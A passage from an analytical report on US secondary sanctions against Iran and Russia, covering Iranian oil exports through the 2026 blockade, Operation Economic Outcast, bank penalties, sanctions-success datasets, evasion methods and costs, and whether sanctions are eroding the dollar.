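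|---|---:|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 | Before the main oil sanctions |
| Late 2013 | 1.1 | American sanctions and an EU embargo |
| Early 2018 | 2.5 | Relief under the nuclear agreement |
| 2020 | 0.4 | American sanctions without European support, and the pandemic |
| 2023 | 1.3 | The same sanctions, weakly enforced |
| 2024 | 1.5 | The same |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | 1.8 | Stricter enforcement, then war |
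| September to November 2026 | Near zero | A US naval blockade |

Secondary sanctions caused only part of the fall in Iran's oil exports between 2011 and 2013. According to Katzman's figures, the European Union bought about 600,000 barrels a day from Iran in 2011 and almost none in 2013. That drop accounted for about two-fifths of Iran's lost exports, and it resulted from the EU's own embargo.

The American threat mattered more in Asia and Turkey. Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey each cut their purchases of Iranian oil by about 40 percent, and China by about a quarter. Senators had suggested cuts of 18 percent for keeping an exemption from the 2011 law. Three such cuts in a row would leave a buyer with 55 percent of its original imports, close to the roughly 60 percent that the four countries kept. But the EU had also stopped European insurers from covering tankers carrying Iranian oil,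 which made the trade harder for Asian buyers.

At about $105 a barrel, the drop in exports reduced Iran's yearly oil sales from roughly $96 billion to $42 billion. The American rule of February 2013 kept much of that money in the buyers' countries, so Iran could not spend it freely. The rial lost more than half its value against the dollar between early 2012 and early 2014.

The campaign that began in 2018 is a better test of secondary sanctions, because European governments opposed it. Many European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a large gas project, saying that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing. The United States gave eight buyers of Iranian oil temporary exemptions in November 2018 and ended them the following May. India, Japan and South Korea then stopped buying, although India's stated policy was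 to follow only United Nations sanctions. By 2020 Iran was exporting less than a fifth as much oil as in early 2018. The pandemic cut demand for oil that year, but most of the fall in Iran's exports came before the pandemic.

China was the main exception, and the United States found that punishing large Chinese companies could cause wider economic damage. In September 2019 OFAC sanctioned two subsidiaries of COSCO, a Chinese state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. Charterers avoided COSCO's tankers, and the cost of hiring other tankers rose sharply around the world. OFAC lifted the sanctions on the larger subsidiary four months after imposing them.

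Iran's oil exports recovered after 2021, although the law changed little. The Biden administration wanted to revive the nuclear agreement and enforced the oil sanctions less strictly. Most of the oil went to China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, which had little American business to lose. Japan, South Korea and India did not return as regular customers, so the threat of sanctions still worked in most of Iran's former markets, but China bought enough to restore much of Iran's income. In 2024 Iran exported 1.5 million barrels a day, worth about $41 billion a year at $75 a barrel before discounts, almost as much as in 2013.

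From March 2025 the second Trump administration put several Chinese refineries and port terminals on the SDN List. Iran still exported nearly 650 million barrels of oil in the year to April 2026, mostly to China, according to Bloomberg's *Iran's Main Oil Terminals Remain Empty as US Blockade Bites* (2026). That is about 1.8 million barrels a day, more than in the years of weak enforcement.

### Did the pressure produce the 2015 agreement?

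The timing suggests that sanctions helped push Iran towards a nuclear agreement. Iran's income collapsed in 2012, and in June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to reduce the country's isolation and improve the economy. His government signed an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013. In the talks that followed, Iran's main demand was relief from the oil and banking sanctions, and it accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment to get it.

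But Washington had also changed its position. It had long demanded that Iran stop enrichment altogether, but by the time of the interim agreement it was willing to accept a limited programme. American officials had opened a secret channel to Iran through Oman in 2012, before Rouhani's election, so his victory cannot explain why Iran first agreed to talk, although it probably made a deal easier.

Iran's nuclear progress may explain the American concession. The number of Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. On this reading, years of sanctions had failed to stop the programme, so the United States settled for limiting it. The larger programme also gave Iran more to offer in a deal. Israel's threats to bomb Iranian nuclear sites gave the United States and Iran a further reason to negotiate.

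The fall in oil prices, which some observers also cite, may have made Iran more eager to finish the final agreement. It cannot explain the interim agreement, because prices did not begin their long fall until mid-2014.

In the roughly comparable campaign of 2018 to 2020, Iran lost a larger share of its oil exports than before but made no similar concession. The Trump administration had made twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment and withdraw its forces from Syria. Iran stayed within the nuclear agreement's limits for about a year after the United States left the agreement, then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons and far above the agreement's limit of 3.67 percent.

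Lost income was therefore not enough to make Iran concede. The most plausible account of the 2015 agreement is that sanctions made Iran willing to offer concessions in exchange for relief, and that the American offer on enrichment made the terms acceptable. But the two campaigns also differed in other ways. Europe and the United Nations supported the pressure in 2013, and by 2018 Iran had seen the United States abandon one agreement and had less reason to trust it with another.

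### The blockade of 2026

When the Treasury began its latest campaign, Iran was already under military attack and struggling to ship its oil out of the Gulf. The war began on 28 February, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump says he and Xi agree to keep Iran from having nuclear* (2026). The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. Around the same time, the Treasury launched Economic Fury, a sanctions campaign that preceded the latest one, and announced that it would not renew its waivers for Iranian crude, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reports.

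An interim peace deal briefly lifted the blockade, and Iran rushed to export oil. The extra cargoes sold slowly. AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026) attributes this to the cheaper crude that the teapots could get from Iraq, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. US sanctions returned in the second week of July, and the Navy restored the blockade on 13 July.

### Operation Economic Outcast

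Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast against Iran on 24 August 2026. American officials would give every country a deadline to close down the Iranian business that the Treasury had identified, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. If a country missed its deadline, the Treasury would act itself. As an example, Bessent said that every branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with offices abroad, had to close.

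The measures that took effect that day were more modest. OFAC extended the risk of secondary sanctions to five sectors, including shipping and gold, and listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships. They included at least 15 companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, none of which was a bank. Most of these companies had allegedly bought laboratory and missile-related equipment for Iran or moved money to pay for it.

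OFAC also suspended licences for some family remittances to Iran, academic exchanges and sporting events. The law firm Debevoise pointed out that these licences had given the Iranian government no meaningful support. Its *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) described the new sanctions as limited "notwithstanding the sweeping rhetoric" and the campaign as mainly an attempt to frighten Iran's remaining partners. Bessent said he was giving everyone a chance to "remedy" their behaviour. Mueller's *Bessent expands threat of secondary sanctions on Iran* (2026) linked this restraint to the administration's fight against inflation.

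Action against banks followed over the next two months:

- **Banque Misr (Egypt).** On 28 August FinCEN announced its proposal against the bank's UAE branches. Bessent had promised a sanction on a financial institution by the end of that week, but the proposal had no immediate legal force, and the public had until 1 October to comment. OFAC separately listed the manager of Bank Melli's Dubai branch.
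- **Golden Global Bank (Turkey).** On 4 September OFAC froze the US assets of this small investment bank and two subsidiaries. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* alleges that its founders set it up to bring Iranian oil money from China to Turkey, where money changers could turn it into cash and gold. It puts the transactions for the Revolutionary Guard's foreign arm at tens of millions of dollars.
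- **VTB (Russia).** OFAC listed VTB over its alleged part in Iranian sanctions evasion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*.
- **International Development Bank (Iraq).** OFAC listed this bank on 15 October, along with Iranian offshore banks, oil intermediaries and currency exchange houses. *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank* (2026) reports the Treasury's claim that Iranian companies had founded it to supply Iran with dollars. The State Department listed a Cuban bank the same day. The Treasury accused that bank of serving an Iranian one since at least 2022.

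VTB was by far the largest of these banks, but the Iran listing added little to the sanctions it already faced. OFAC had frozen its US assets under the main Russia order, when VTB held nearly 20 percent of Russia's banking assets, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Blocking Sanctions on VTB Bank and Other Major Russian Financial Institutions*. Foreign banks had also risked secondary sanctions for serving VTB since June 2024, and the Iran listing gave them another legal reason to avoid it.

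Golden Global and the Iraqi bank were small enough to punish without much risk to the United States, and the Treasury again spared giant banks. In early September the Associated Press judged that the effort to make Iran's partners cut ties with it had so far "fallen flat" (*U.S. sanctions Turkish bank, accusing it of helping Iran transfer oil revenue*, 2026). Bessent's explanation was that countries needed time to withdraw without upsetting the global financial system.

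### China and the September summit

China receives more than 80 percent of Iran's oil shipments, usually by indirect routes, so no campaign against Iranian oil can succeed without changing what Chinese buyers do. The Chinese government responded to Outcast by condemning "illegal unilateral sanctions" and promising to protect its interests. A foreign ministry spokesman said China's cooperation with Iran was lawful and others should not disrupt it.

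Analysts doubted that Washington would press the point. Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in September, and both governments wanted to preserve their trade truce. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge*, Edgard Kagan of CSIS noted that Bessent had carefully avoided specific threats against China. Kagan expected Beijing to do as little as possible without openly defying the United States. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, thought China might buy less oil to help end the conflict over Hormuz, but would not help to destroy Iran's economy.

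China may have gained bargaining power from the campaign. Fulco's *Why China Is Unlikely To Pressure Iran Ahead Of Trump-Xi Summit* describes Beijing as drawing attention to its influence over Tehran before the meeting. If Washington needs China's help with Iran, it has to offer something in return or at least avoid a quarrel.

Trump and Xi announced no agreement on Iranian oil or Chinese banks at the summit, held from 23 to 25 September. Trump confirmed that they had discussed the war but gave no details. The US ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that Trump had called support for Iran's war effort unacceptable and that China had made a "commitment not to engage in assistance", according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026). It is unclear whether buying oil counts as assistance. Al-Monitor's *Despite fanfare, Xi shows Trump no sign of breaking with Iran* (2026) concluded that China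 had considerable influence over Iran but little reason to use it to benefit the United States.

After the summit, OFAC continued to list smaller companies in China and Hong Kong, including suppliers to Iran's defence ministry on 29 September. It still did not penalise any large Chinese bank.

### Why Iran's exports stopped

Iran's crude exports fell from almost 1 million barrels a day in July to nothing after late August. The evidence suggests that the Navy caused the drop, rather than the sanctions campaign Bessent launched at almost exactly the same time.

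No loaded Iranian tanker had escaped the area since the middle of July, six weeks before the launch, according to the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran (UANI), cited by Bloomberg. Tankers kept loading for a while, but satellite images analysed by Bloomberg show none at the crude terminals of Kharg Island, which handles almost all of Iran's crude exports, between late August and mid-October. The maritime analysis firm Windward found no sign of loading after 17 September by the Iran-linked tankers that still broadcast their positions, according to MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026). Nearly half of the 47 tankers in the Gulf were not broadcasting, but an automated search of satellite images found none of those at Kharg's terminals either.

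Prices also suggest a shortage of supply. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites*, report that prices jumped in the week before the launch as sellers ran short of cargoes. If Chinese refineries had become afraid to buy, Iranian sellers would have had to offer larger discounts. Buyers paid more even though the threat of more sanctions was already in the news that week.

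Iran also had oil on tankers off Malaysia, already beyond the blockade. There were about 70 million barrels there in January. By 20 November at most 3.8 million remained, according to MarineLink's *Iranian Floating Crude Storage Drops to Under 4 Million Barrels* (2026). Twenty sanctioned tankers were meanwhile waiting off Sri Lanka, apparently empty. Much of the oil had gone before August, and the figures do not show who bought the rest. But they give no sign that Outcast left Iran with oil in Asia that it could not sell.

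The closure of Hormuz disrupted the whole region's exports, but danger in the strait is unlikely to explain why Iran, which controls one shore, exported almost no crude. Saudi Arabia, Iraq, the UAE and four other Gulf producers together exported more than 83 percent of their pre-war volume in November, as Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) reports. The comparison is imperfect because some of these producers can bypass the strait by pipeline.

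In *The US Blockade of Iran Holds* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks also credits the blockade, noting that China's crude imports were down from their pre-war level by about 2 million barrels a day, the amount Iran used to export. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other Gulf producers were also exporting nearly 4 million barrels a day less than before the war, and China was one of their main customers too.

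Iran was still exporting some refined oil products to buyers in the region and in Asia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Press TV's *Iran continues to export oil products despite US blockade* (2026). The Iranian state owns Press TV and has an interest in making the blockade look porous, but the Journal does not share that interest. Iran's total loss of income is therefore smaller than the figures for crude oil alone imply.

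Outcast may still have closed accounts or discouraged traders in ways that tanker data cannot show. The blockade makes any such effect on oil almost impossible to detect, because it is hard to tell whether a buyer would refuse oil that no ship can deliver. The pressure had not changed Iran's policy by the start of December either. At least 18 crude tankers came under attack around Hormuz in November, close to October's record, and UANI's *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) of 4 December reports that the attacks and the blockade were continuing.

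### Trade with Russia after December 2023

The effect of threatening banks is easier to see with the Russia order of December 2023, because no navy was stopping the goods. Banks reacted long before OFAC used the order against any of them. In February 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional Chinese bank that many Russian importers relied on, told customers it would stop handling business with Russia. Larger Chinese banks delayed or returned payments, especially for electronics and machinery. Banks in Turkey and the UAE closed accounts held by Russian companies or demanded more paperwork.

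Trade fell soon afterwards. China's exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier and about 14 percent lower in April. Turkey's were down by about a third in the first quarter. The yearly figures differ much more between the two countries:

| Exports to Russia | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From China | $111 billion | $115.5 billion | +4% |
| From Turkey | $10.9 billion | $8.6 billion | −21% |

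The dip in Chinese exports lasted until about the summer, but they were growing again by August and set a record for the year as a whole. Turkish exports did not recover that year. Turkish banks borrow heavily from Western lenders and had no obvious substitute for them, while Chinese exporters could turn to small regional banks with little dollar business.

The UAE does not publish comparable monthly figures. Its non-oil imports from and exports to Russia totalled about $11.5 billion in 2024, slightly more than in 2023. That total includes gold and other goods unrelated to the war, so electronics trade could have fallen even though the total rose.

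The effect was larger for the goods the United States cared about most. It and its allies keep a list of "high-priority" items that Russia needs for weapons, such as chips and machine tools. China's monthly exports of these items to Russia fell from about $600 million in December 2023 to roughly half that in spring 2024. The December figure was unusually high, perhaps because importers were hurrying to beat the sanctions, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. The United States was also tightening export controls and listing individual Chinese suppliers at the time.

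OFAC widened its definition of the military-industrial base in June 2024, which caused a second round of payment trouble. Even so, Russia's total imports for 2024 were less than 1 percent below those of 2023, according to Russian customs figures. Importers had found other banks and intermediaries but paid more to use them, so the sanctions on banks acted something like a tax on Russian imports and left most of the trade in place.

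The December order aimed to cut Russia's supply of equipment more than its income, and it exempted much energy trade. Russia's budget revenue from oil and gas rose by about a quarter in 2024. The government continued the war and increased military spending.

### Rosneft and Lukoil

On 22 October 2025, the United States directly targeted Russia's income by adding Rosneft and Lukoil, which produced about half of the country's oil, to the SDN List. The listing was formally a primary sanction, but it also worked as a secondary one because any foreign bank that handled a significant payment for either company now risked its US accounts. OFAC gave most buyers until 21 November to finish existing business.

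Large companies with Western business reacted first. India's Reliance Industries, which had a long-term supply contract with Rosneft, stopped importing Russian crude into its export refinery on 20 November. Chinese state oil companies suspended purchases of seaborne Russian oil. Lukoil announced within days that it would sell its foreign assets, and buyers needed OFAC's permission.

The listing was one cause of the fall in India's imports that December, but Reliance also had to prepare for a January 2026 EU ban on fuel made from Russian crude. Other Indian refineries kept buying from Russian sellers that were not on the list.

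The volume of oil leaving Russian ports fell much less than Indian purchases did. Some cargoes went to China, and others stayed at sea longer while sellers looked for buyers. Russia's losses came mainly from lower prices. The discount on its main export crude, measured at Russian ports against the international benchmark, widened from a little over $10 a barrel to more than $20. On seaborne exports of about 3.5 million barrels a day, an extra $10 discount would cost nearly $13 billion over a full year. Russia's actual loss would be smaller, because some of that money goes to traders and shipowners with Russian connections.

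Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter in 2025, mostly because of lower world prices and a stronger rouble. The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil were in force for only the last ten weeks of the year.

The war with Iran then weakened the pressure. It raised oil prices and took Gulf crude off the market, which gave India and others a strong reason to return to Russian suppliers. The same shortage made Washington reluctant to punish them, as Trump's waiver of the Graham Act in October 2026 showed. Secondary sanctions on oil are easiest to enforce when buyers can get oil elsewhere. For this reason, the oil provisions of the 2011 law on Iran's central bank applied only if the president found that other countries were supplying enough oil.

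Russia was still at war in Ukraine in late 2026. It entered settlement talks after the October 2025 listings, but it had also negotiated earlier in 2025, and it kept its main demands.

### What do the datasets on sanctions show?

Iran and Russia are only two cases, but researchers have also estimated how often sanctions succeed in general. The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg (2007), covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and counts 34 percent of its observations as successes. Sanctions meant to obtain modest policy changes succeeded about half the time, while those meant to disrupt a military campaign, as US sanctions on Russia are, succeeded about a fifth of the time.

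These rates depend on judgement. The study scores each case from 1 to 4, separately, on how far the target met the demand and how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. If a researcher gives the 2015 nuclear agreement a 3 for its result and judges the sanctions' contribution substantial, also a 3, the product is 9 and the case is a success. If the researcher gives more credit to the American concession on enrichment and scores the sanctions at 2, the product is 6 and the case is a failure.

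Robert Pape used a stricter standard in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided 18 of the others. His critics replied that he expected sanctions to work alone, when governments usually combine them with other tools. The same problem arises with Iran, which is under both sanctions and a blockade. If Tehran gives in during 2027, researchers will have to judge how much each contributed.

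Counting the successful threats Drezner describes can also change the success rate a great deal. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Forty give in at once, and the government imposes sanctions on the other 60, of which 15 later concede. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25 percent (15 of 60). Including the targets that gave in to the threat alone raises the rate to 55 percent (55 of 100).

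The success rate could also be too high, because officials like to publicise threats that worked and have little reason to mention the rest. If the government made 50 more threats in private, and dropped them quietly when the targets refused, the true rate would be 55 in 150, or 37 percent.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, is meant to correct for this by including threats. The Global Sanctions Data Base covers more cases and more recent years, but its measure of success relies largely on what governments and the press have said about the sanctions' aims and results. Both datasets mainly record disputes between a sanctioning government and its target, and neither was built to track whether a bank in a third country closed an account.

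That omission is serious for secondary sanctions. Chinese banks turned away Russian payments throughout 2024, but OFAC first listed a third-country bank under the new order in January 2025, when it chose Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. A count of penalties would be zero for 2024, when the threat had its greatest effect on trade, and would jump in the autumn of 2026, when OFAC was listing banks under Outcast but the effect on Iran's oil sales was hard to find.

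The choice of targets also lowers the measured success rate. Washington tends to use secondary sanctions after ordinary ones have failed, against governments that regard the dispute as vital to their security. Iran and Russia would probably have resisted most other forms of pressure too. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early found that sanctions fail more often when third countries trade with the target. Secondary sanctions are meant to prevent such trade, but governments use them mostly where it is already large. A simple comparison of cases with and without secondary sanctions could therefore make them look harmful even if they helped.

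A better test would follow banks that received a warning and similar banks that did not, and compare their later business with the target. The Treasury is best placed to run it, starting with the 120 banks it briefed about Iran.

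## How do targets get around the sanctions, and does this weaken the dollar?

The United States can deter a foreign bank or refinery only if the firm has American business to lose and is likely to be caught. Iran and Russia have therefore looked for partners that need little from the United States and for payments that are hard for American investigators to trace. These workarounds have preserved much of their trade, though on worse terms. There is much weaker evidence for critics' claim that overuse of sanctions is driving the world away from the dollar.

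### The teapot refineries

The teapots, small Chinese refineries mostly in Shandong province, bought most of Iran's oil before the blockade of 2026. They sell their fuel in China, borrow from Chinese banks and can pay for crude in yuan. China's state oil companies, which have dollar debts and foreign oilfields to protect, largely stopped buying Iranian crude in 2019.

Suppose a teapot buys 50,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day for $5 a barrel less than similar crude. It saves about $91 million a year. If an American penalty would cost it only $20 million a year, it should keep buying even if the penalty is certain.

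The refinery's bank can be just as hard to deter. Some observers quoted by Asia Times expect China's large international banks to obey American sanctions while small local banks continue to settle trade with Iran. Washington would then have to act against banks with little to lose. In April 2026 Bessent said the United States had sent warning letters to two Chinese banks, which he did not name.

OFAC put five of these refineries on the SDN List between March 2025 and April 2026. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the first refineries listed were struggling to obtain crude and were selling their products under other names. The fifth, Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, is far larger than a typical teapot and has more foreign trade to lose. Eight days after OFAC listed it, Beijing ordered Chinese firms not to comply with the sanctions on any of the five. The refineries' banks now risk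 American penalties if they follow that order (Trivium China, *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions*, 2026).

The teapots buy Iranian oil because it is cheap, and they will switch when other crude is cheaper. In July 2026 they turned to rival Gulf crude, which was selling for $5 to $8 a barrel below the Brent benchmark, while Iranian Light was $2 to $3 below it, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iran's oil sales slow*.

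### Payments that American banks cannot see or recognise

If a teapot (a small independent Chinese refinery) pays in yuan through Chinese banks, no American bank can screen the payment or freeze the money. Secondary sanctions still apply, but investigators lose the bank records that would have helped them find the payment, so the refinery is less likely to be penalised.

The seller then has to find a use for the yuan. Russia can spend them easily because it imports so much from China, and Russian officials say the two countries settle more than 90 percent of their trade in yuan and roubles. Russia had more trouble spending rupees. In 2023 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia had billions of them in Indian banks and could not use them.

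Targets can avoid most cross-border payments by offsetting one trade against another. If a Chinese refinery owes Iran for oil, and Iran owes a Chinese builder for a railway, the two debts can cancel each other, leaving no transfer for foreign banks to block. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that up to $8.4 billion of Iranian oil money had paid for Chinese construction work in Iran this way in 2024, which would be about a fifth of Iran's oil sales. Chinese media cited by Asia Times describe a similar arrangement at Bank of Kunlun, in which matched trade flows replace dollar transfers.

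Targets can even use the dollar by working through front companies and exchange houses, which are firms licensed to change currency and send money for customers. Iranian exchange houses pay and collect through companies abroad that have no visible connection with Iran, so a bank in Dubai or New York sees an ordinary trading firm. The threat of sanctions can't deter the bank if it doesn't know that Iran is involved. When OFAC lists one front company, the people behind it can register another.

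The US Treasury says Iran's central bank oversees a system for evading sanctions, using dozens of exchange houses and bank affiliates called "rahbar companies" (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). Sellers also disguise Iranian oil, often by blending it with other crude and labelling it Malaysian (Baker McKenzie, *FinCEN Issues Alert on IRGC Money Laundering Through Front Companies*).

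A buyer can send digital tokens to a seller without going through a bank. FinCEN (2026) warned American banks in May that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using them. But many traders prefer stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar, and the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. The U.S. Treasury says its actions have led to the freezing of nearly $500 million in cryptocurrency linked to the Iranian government.

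Russian traders have tried to avoid this weakness with a token backed by roubles. The firm behind it, A7, runs a wider payment network. The law firm Ballard Spahr reports that FinCEN and OFAC took joint action against that network on 1 October 2026 as part of the campaign against Iran. A rouble token is harder for the United States to freeze but also less useful, because few sellers outside Russia's own trade want roubles.

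### FinCEN's estimate of Iranian shadow banking

FinCEN uses "shadow banking" to mean the front companies, banks and money changers that Iran uses to move funds past sanctions. On 23 November 2026 it published an analysis identifying about $14.7 billion of activity potentially linked to this network between January 2025 and August 2026. The largest route ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE and carried about $2.6 billion (Newsroom America, *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking*, 2026). The next two largest ran to the UAE from Singapore and Britain and carried a little under $1 billion each. Companies in the UAE took part in $11.3 billion of the total (Christenson, *Treasury uncovers nearly $15B in possible Iranian shadow banking networks*, 2026).

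The data come from American financial institutions, which must report suspicious activity to FinCEN. The previous edition, FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), explains how the agency turned such reports into a total for 2024. FinCEN gathered the reports and additional records of correspondent payments, then kept only transactions of $500,000 or more whose link to Iran it could corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, or $4.4 million each on average. Just 166 companies accounted for 95 percent of the activity. Likely shell companies, which exist only on paper, took part in 56 percent of the activity by value.

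The $9 billion total leaves out a great deal, because it counts only payments that passed through correspondent accounts at American banks and that a bank found suspicious. It also excludes smaller payments and the yuan that teapot refineries pay through Chinese banks.

The method can overcount too. If an oil trader sends $10 million to a shell company in Hong Kong, which sends it on to another in Dubai, the two transfers add $20 million to the total, although Iran has earned at most $10 million. FinCEN warns that the reports may also include lawful business and attempted payments that never went through. The total therefore doesn't measure Iran's income, which could be higher or lower. If FinCEN used the same method in 2026, its new total has the same limits.

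The old total works out at $750 million a month and the new one at $735 million, but the small difference is not reliable evidence that more than a year of tighter sanctions had no effect. FinCEN collected reports for seven months after the last transactions for the first edition, but for less than three months for the second, so it probably missed some of the payments made in mid-2026. Its own alerts may also have led banks to report more, which would raise the new total. The war also disrupted Iran's trade, and Operation Economic Outcast began only in the last week of the period.

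Either edition shows how useful the dollar remains, even to people with strong reasons to avoid it. Iran's networks sent billions of dollars through American banks, accepting the risk that a single match against a sanctions list could freeze the money.

### What evasion costs

Evading the sanctions costs Iran money in at least three ways. Iran sells its oil at a discount, pays the people who move the proceeds, and cannot spend some of its earnings where it likes.

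Traders reported discounts on Iranian Light of about $3 to $12 a barrel between 2023 and 2025. Payment fees are harder to establish. Russian importers reported commissions of several percent in 2024, but Iran's costs may differ. The table applies three sets of assumptions to Iran's exports in 2024, which were 1.5 million barrels a day at about $75 a barrel before discounts. The last row covers the case where Iran can spend a quarter of its remaining income only in China, where it gets worse value than elsewhere.

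| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discount of $3, $5 or $12 a barrel | $1.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Payment fees of 2, 5 or 10 percent | $0.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Overpaying by 5, 10 or 20 percent on tied purchases | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.9 billion** | **$5.6 billion** | **$11.6 billion** |
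| **Share of full-price sales** | **7%** | **14%** | **28%** |

The estimate omits the extra cost of old tankers and indirect routes, and the money that intermediaries steal. Even so, its middle figure is only about a tenth of the $54 billion a year that Iran lost when its exports collapsed between 2011 and 2013, so a target will pay a good deal to keep selling.

A target may be unable to use even the money it earns from sales that the United States permits. South Korea held about $7 billion that it owed Iran for permitted oil sales, and by 2023 a weaker won had helped reduce its value to about $6 billion. The money then moved to Qatar for humanitarian purchases, but within weeks the United States and Qatar agreed to withhold it.

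Discounts are a poor measure of evasion costs in 2026 because they also depend on how much other oil is available. With Gulf supplies disrupted, Iranian Light for July delivery to China was only $1 below Brent, even after a price cut, according to IranOilGas Network's *Iranian oil discounts widen as Chinese teapots buying slows*. In early November, by contrast, Russia's main export crude sold at its steepest discount in more than three years. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Discounts Hit 3-Year High as Middle East Supplies Recover* (2026) attributes this to recovering Middle Eastern supplies and lower Indian purchases.

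### Has the dollar lost ground?

Iran can get around much of an oil embargo without affecting the dollar's position. Its oil sales in all of 2024 were worth about 2 percent of what CHIPS, the American clearing system, settles in a single day. A few regional Chinese banks can handle that trade in yuan while almost everyone else keeps using dollars.

The broader measures point in different directions:

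| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dollar share of central banks' currency reserves | 71% (1999) | about 57% (late 2025) |
| Yuan share of the same reserves | 2.8% (early 2022) | about 2% (late 2025) |
| Currency trades with the dollar on one side | 88% (2022) | 89% (2025) |
| Currency trades with the yuan on one side | 7% (2022) | 8.5% (2025) |
| Dollar share of payments over Swift | about 40% (late 2021) | 49.6% (September 2026) |
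| Yearly payments through CIPS | 80 trillion yuan (2021) | 175 trillion yuan (2024) |

The usual evidence that the dollar is weakening is its falling share of the world's foreign exchange reserves. Most of that fall came before the 2022 sanctions on Russia. The share dropped by about 12 percentage points between 1999 and 2021, a little over half a point a year. It has since fallen by about half a point a year, so the decline has not accelerated.

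Exchange rates distort these shares as well. Suppose central banks hold $60 billion in dollars and $40 billion in other currencies. If the dollar falls 10 percent against those currencies, they become worth $44.4 billion and the dollar's share drops from 60 to 57 percent, even though nobody has sold any dollars. The International Monetary Fund attributed more than nine-tenths of the fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025 to exchange-rate movements.

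Eurozone banks changed payment systems in 2023, which probably removed some euro payments from Swift's count and made the dollar's rise in the payment figures look larger than it was.

CIPS, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, carries some yuan payments that Swift's figures miss. China opened it in 2015 to clear yuan payments between Chinese and foreign banks. The value it handled more than doubled in three years, to about $24 trillion in 2024. That was a little under $100 billion a day, about a twentieth of the daily value that CHIPS settled in 2025. Most of the foreign banks connected directly to CIPS are branches or subsidiaries of Chinese banks, and many of its payments still rely on Swift messages. The system offers a way round American banks, but largely for trade and investment that involve China.

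### Gradual erosion or network effects?

Those who expect the dollar's role to erode argue that sanctions push countries to pay the fixed costs of setting up an alternative. Once a Russian importer has opened a yuan account and its bank has found correspondents in China, later payments are easy, and every new user makes the yuan more useful to the others. The shift away from the dollar could be slow for years and then speed up.

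Central banks have already diversified their reserves. In *The Stealth Erosion of Dollar Dominance* (2022), Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell found that about a quarter of the shift away from the dollar since 1999 had gone into yuan, and the rest into the currencies of smaller economies such as Australia, Canada and South Korea. These smaller economies are mostly American allies, so fear of sanctions is an unlikely motive for holding their currencies. Better returns and cheaper trading are more plausible motives.

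Central banks' gold purchases better support the argument that sanctions erode the dollar's role. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, roughly double their average over the previous decade. The same economists found in a later study that countries under financial sanctions tended to increase the share of gold in their reserves. But the freezing of about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 probably frightened central banks most. That was a direct sanction by several governments, so it gave central banks no particular reason to blame secondary sanctions. Gold is also impractical for paying for imports such as machine tools.

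The dollar may stay dominant partly because of network effects, meaning that a currency is more useful when more people accept it. A Korean supplier takes dollars because its own suppliers and lenders do. If it accepts yuan from a Turkish importer, it has to find someone who wants yuan or pay to exchange it, usually through the dollar. No single firm gains much by switching first. China also restricts the movement of capital, so a government that fears Washington may not feel safer with its savings under Beijing's control. The euro, the pound and the yen offer such a government limited protection, because their issuers joined the sanctions on Russia.

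Both sides expect sanctioned countries and China itself to use more yuan, so growth at CIPS does not show which side is right. A better test is whether the yuan spreads in trade that involves neither China nor a sanctioned country, as the erosion argument implies, or hardly does, as the network argument implies. Matvos and Neiman's data on banking routes favour the network argument so far, since the yuan's role grew a great deal in Belarus but hardly at all outside the most heavily sanctioned countries.

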